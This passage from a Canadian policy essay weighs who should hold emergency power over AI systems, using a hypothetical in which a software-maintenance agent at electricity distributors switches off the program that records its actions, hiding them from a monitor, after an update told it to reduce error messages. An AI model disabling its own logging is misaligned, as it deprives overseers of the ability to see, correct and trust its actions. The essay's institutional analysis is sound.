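Giving the power to the governor general has some appeal because the office already exists, has no commercial interest in AI, and has more public trust than a new panel would at first. Arbour, a retired Supreme Court justice, also has far more experience weighing evidence than most ministers.

C-34 gives many decisions to the "Governor in Council", which in Canadian law means the governor general acting on the cabinet's advice. An override worded that way would in practice belong to the cabinet, so Parliament would have to state that the governor general could act without advice. That would create something close to a new reserve power.

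Using that power would expose her to technical disputes her office cannot settle. Suppose she suspended a model after reading two conflicting reports on its safeguards. The company would publish its own tests, ask who had advised her and challenge her in court. If she were wrong, the mistake would be much easier to prove than a poor judgement about which party leader could govern.

The damage would spread beyond AI policy. A year later the governor general might have to refuse a prime minister an election, and her opponents would bring up the failed order. Parliament could, with some difficulty, replace a panel that lost its reputation, but Canada can't set up a second Crown. Prime ministers would also have a reason to choose governors general for their views on AI, and could advise the removal of one who seemed likely to act.

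An override would also be used more often than the power to refuse an election. Even one order every two or three years would involve the governor general in commercial disputes more often than any of her predecessors dealt with a contested dissolution, and each order would reduce the benefit of her neutrality.

### A faulty agent on a Monday morning

In this hypothetical case, an American company sells an AI agent that maintains software. Several Canadian electricity distributors use it, and on Sunday night the company sends out an update.

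| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | An engineer in Ontario finds that the agent has switched off the program that records its actions. The distributor disconnects the agent and reports it. |
| 04:30 | A distributor in Manitoba finds the same behaviour. The panel's technical staff obtain both sets of records. |
| 07:00 | Two panel members confer by telephone while the third is on a flight. They find that the agent hid its actions from a monitor. |
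| 08:00 | They order the company to stop the agent acting without human approval anywhere in Canada. The company's ordinary chatbot stays online. |
| 10:30 | The company checks that the order is genuine and applies it. Two distributors that buy through American parent companies still have the full agent, so the panel's staff telephone them. |
| Tuesday, 08:00 | The panel publishes its summary. The company finds that the update told the agent to reduce error messages, which it did by turning off the log. |
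| Wednesday, 15:00 | The minister adopts the order, 17 hours before it would lapse. |
| Thursday, 12:00 | The company submits a fix for testing. |
| Friday | A judge confirms the order, noting that two independent records support it and that a narrower one might not have worked. |
| Saturday, 12:00 | The tester completes 300 runs of the corrected agent and finds no missing records. |
| The next Monday | The panel restores the full agent to most customers, but not yet to the distributors. |
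| The next Wednesday | The panel restores it to the distributors and ends the order, a day before the House would have had to vote. |

The 300 runs are useful but do not prove that the agent is safe. If it still hid its actions in 1 per cent of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the fault now occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of runs under test conditions. A real power network may differ from those conditions, which is a good reason to restore the distributors last.

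The order works here because the distributors reported quickly. According to myparliament.ca, the cyber-security bill would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major incident. That is as long as the panel's order can last without a minister. An override would need a much shorter deadline, at least for a first warning by telephone.

The second report is also important because, with records from only one distributor, the company could reasonably have suspected a local fault, and the panel would have had to treat the evidence as unconfirmed. The panel could still have disabled the same ability. The company also helped by cooperating, which it had reason to do because its fix would end the order.

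### The same week with secret evidence

Now suppose that no Canadian distributor notices anything. An American intelligence agency finds the behaviour at a utility in the United States and warns Ottawa, on condition that nobody publishes the details. The company is already in a legal dispute with the American government. The responsible Canadian minister has just announced that the company will build a large data centre in Canada, and opposes any order.

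On Monday morning the panel has a secret summary but no records, so Clause 3 prevents it from suspending the system. The panel votes two to one to disable only unattended action. The clause protects the company against an allegation it cannot see, but it could also leave a dangerous system partly running, because the best evidence of a serious threat may be secret. A minister who thought the danger greater could still order a full suspension and take responsibility for it.

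According to Tuesday's public summary, the agent hid its actions and the evidence is secret. The company replies that its own records contain no evidence of this. It calls the order partisan because one of the two members who voted for it once advised an opposition party, and it accuses Washington of using Canada to punish the company.

The panel is in a worse position than Byng, who could truthfully say that London had not helped him decide. The panel relied on American information, and although nobody in Washington told it what to do, it cannot prove this without revealing what it received. It can partly answer the charge of partisanship by pointing out that every party, including the governing one, vetted the member whom the company is attacking.

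The minister announces on Tuesday afternoon that he will not adopt the order. He cannot end the order early or remove the panel's members, so the design protects them from the dismissal that Kerr feared in 1975. But the company now knows that the order will end on Thursday morning, so it has little reason to submit a fix.

On Wednesday a judge hears the case in private. A security-cleared lawyer argues for the company, as special advocates already do for people facing secret evidence in Canadian immigration cases. The lawyer can challenge the American summary but cannot discuss it freely with the company's engineers, who might have an innocent explanation. The judge finds that the evidence was credible enough to justify this limited order and publishes a short ruling.

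That ruling is a clear improvement on 1926, when no tribunal could judge Byng's decision. An independent judge has seen the evidence within three days, so the company can no longer plausibly claim that the panel invented it. The judge cannot decide whether the minister should adopt the order, because that also depends on how much risk the country should accept.

By Wednesday night the tester has reproduced the behaviour once in 40 attempts. The company says the test was unrealistic. On Thursday the minister refuses to adopt the order and signs his reasons, so the order ends at 08:00. If a power network fails a month later, everyone will know who made the decision. A month without a failure would not show whether the warning was wrong or Canada was lucky.

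The political dispute could continue after the order ends. If the government has no majority, the opposition might propose a vote of no confidence over the minister's refusal. Members could base their votes on the data centre, the budget or their wish for an election, much as the House in 1926 brought down Meighen over his acting ministers. An election would then make the panel's decision a campaign issue, and the panel could not use the secret evidence to answer its critics. The statute cannot reliably prevent this, because convention largely determines what counts as a vote of confidence.

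A second order could revive King's complaint of unequal treatment. Suppose a month later the panel disables the same ability in a rival's agent, and the minister adopts that order. The panel has treated both companies alike, but only the second has lost part of its product for more than three days. The minister might have good reasons, such as that the second order relied on public records from a Canadian hospital and the first on a secret summary. Requiring the minister to explain the difference in writing would help a judge more than it would help the public.

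The prime minister might also ask for a prorogation before the vote of no confidence. The deadlines in clause 5 would not prevent this, because the order would already have ended. The governor general would have to decide whether to let the House vote, much as Jean did in 2008. A governor general who had played no part in stopping the agent would be in a much better position to decide.
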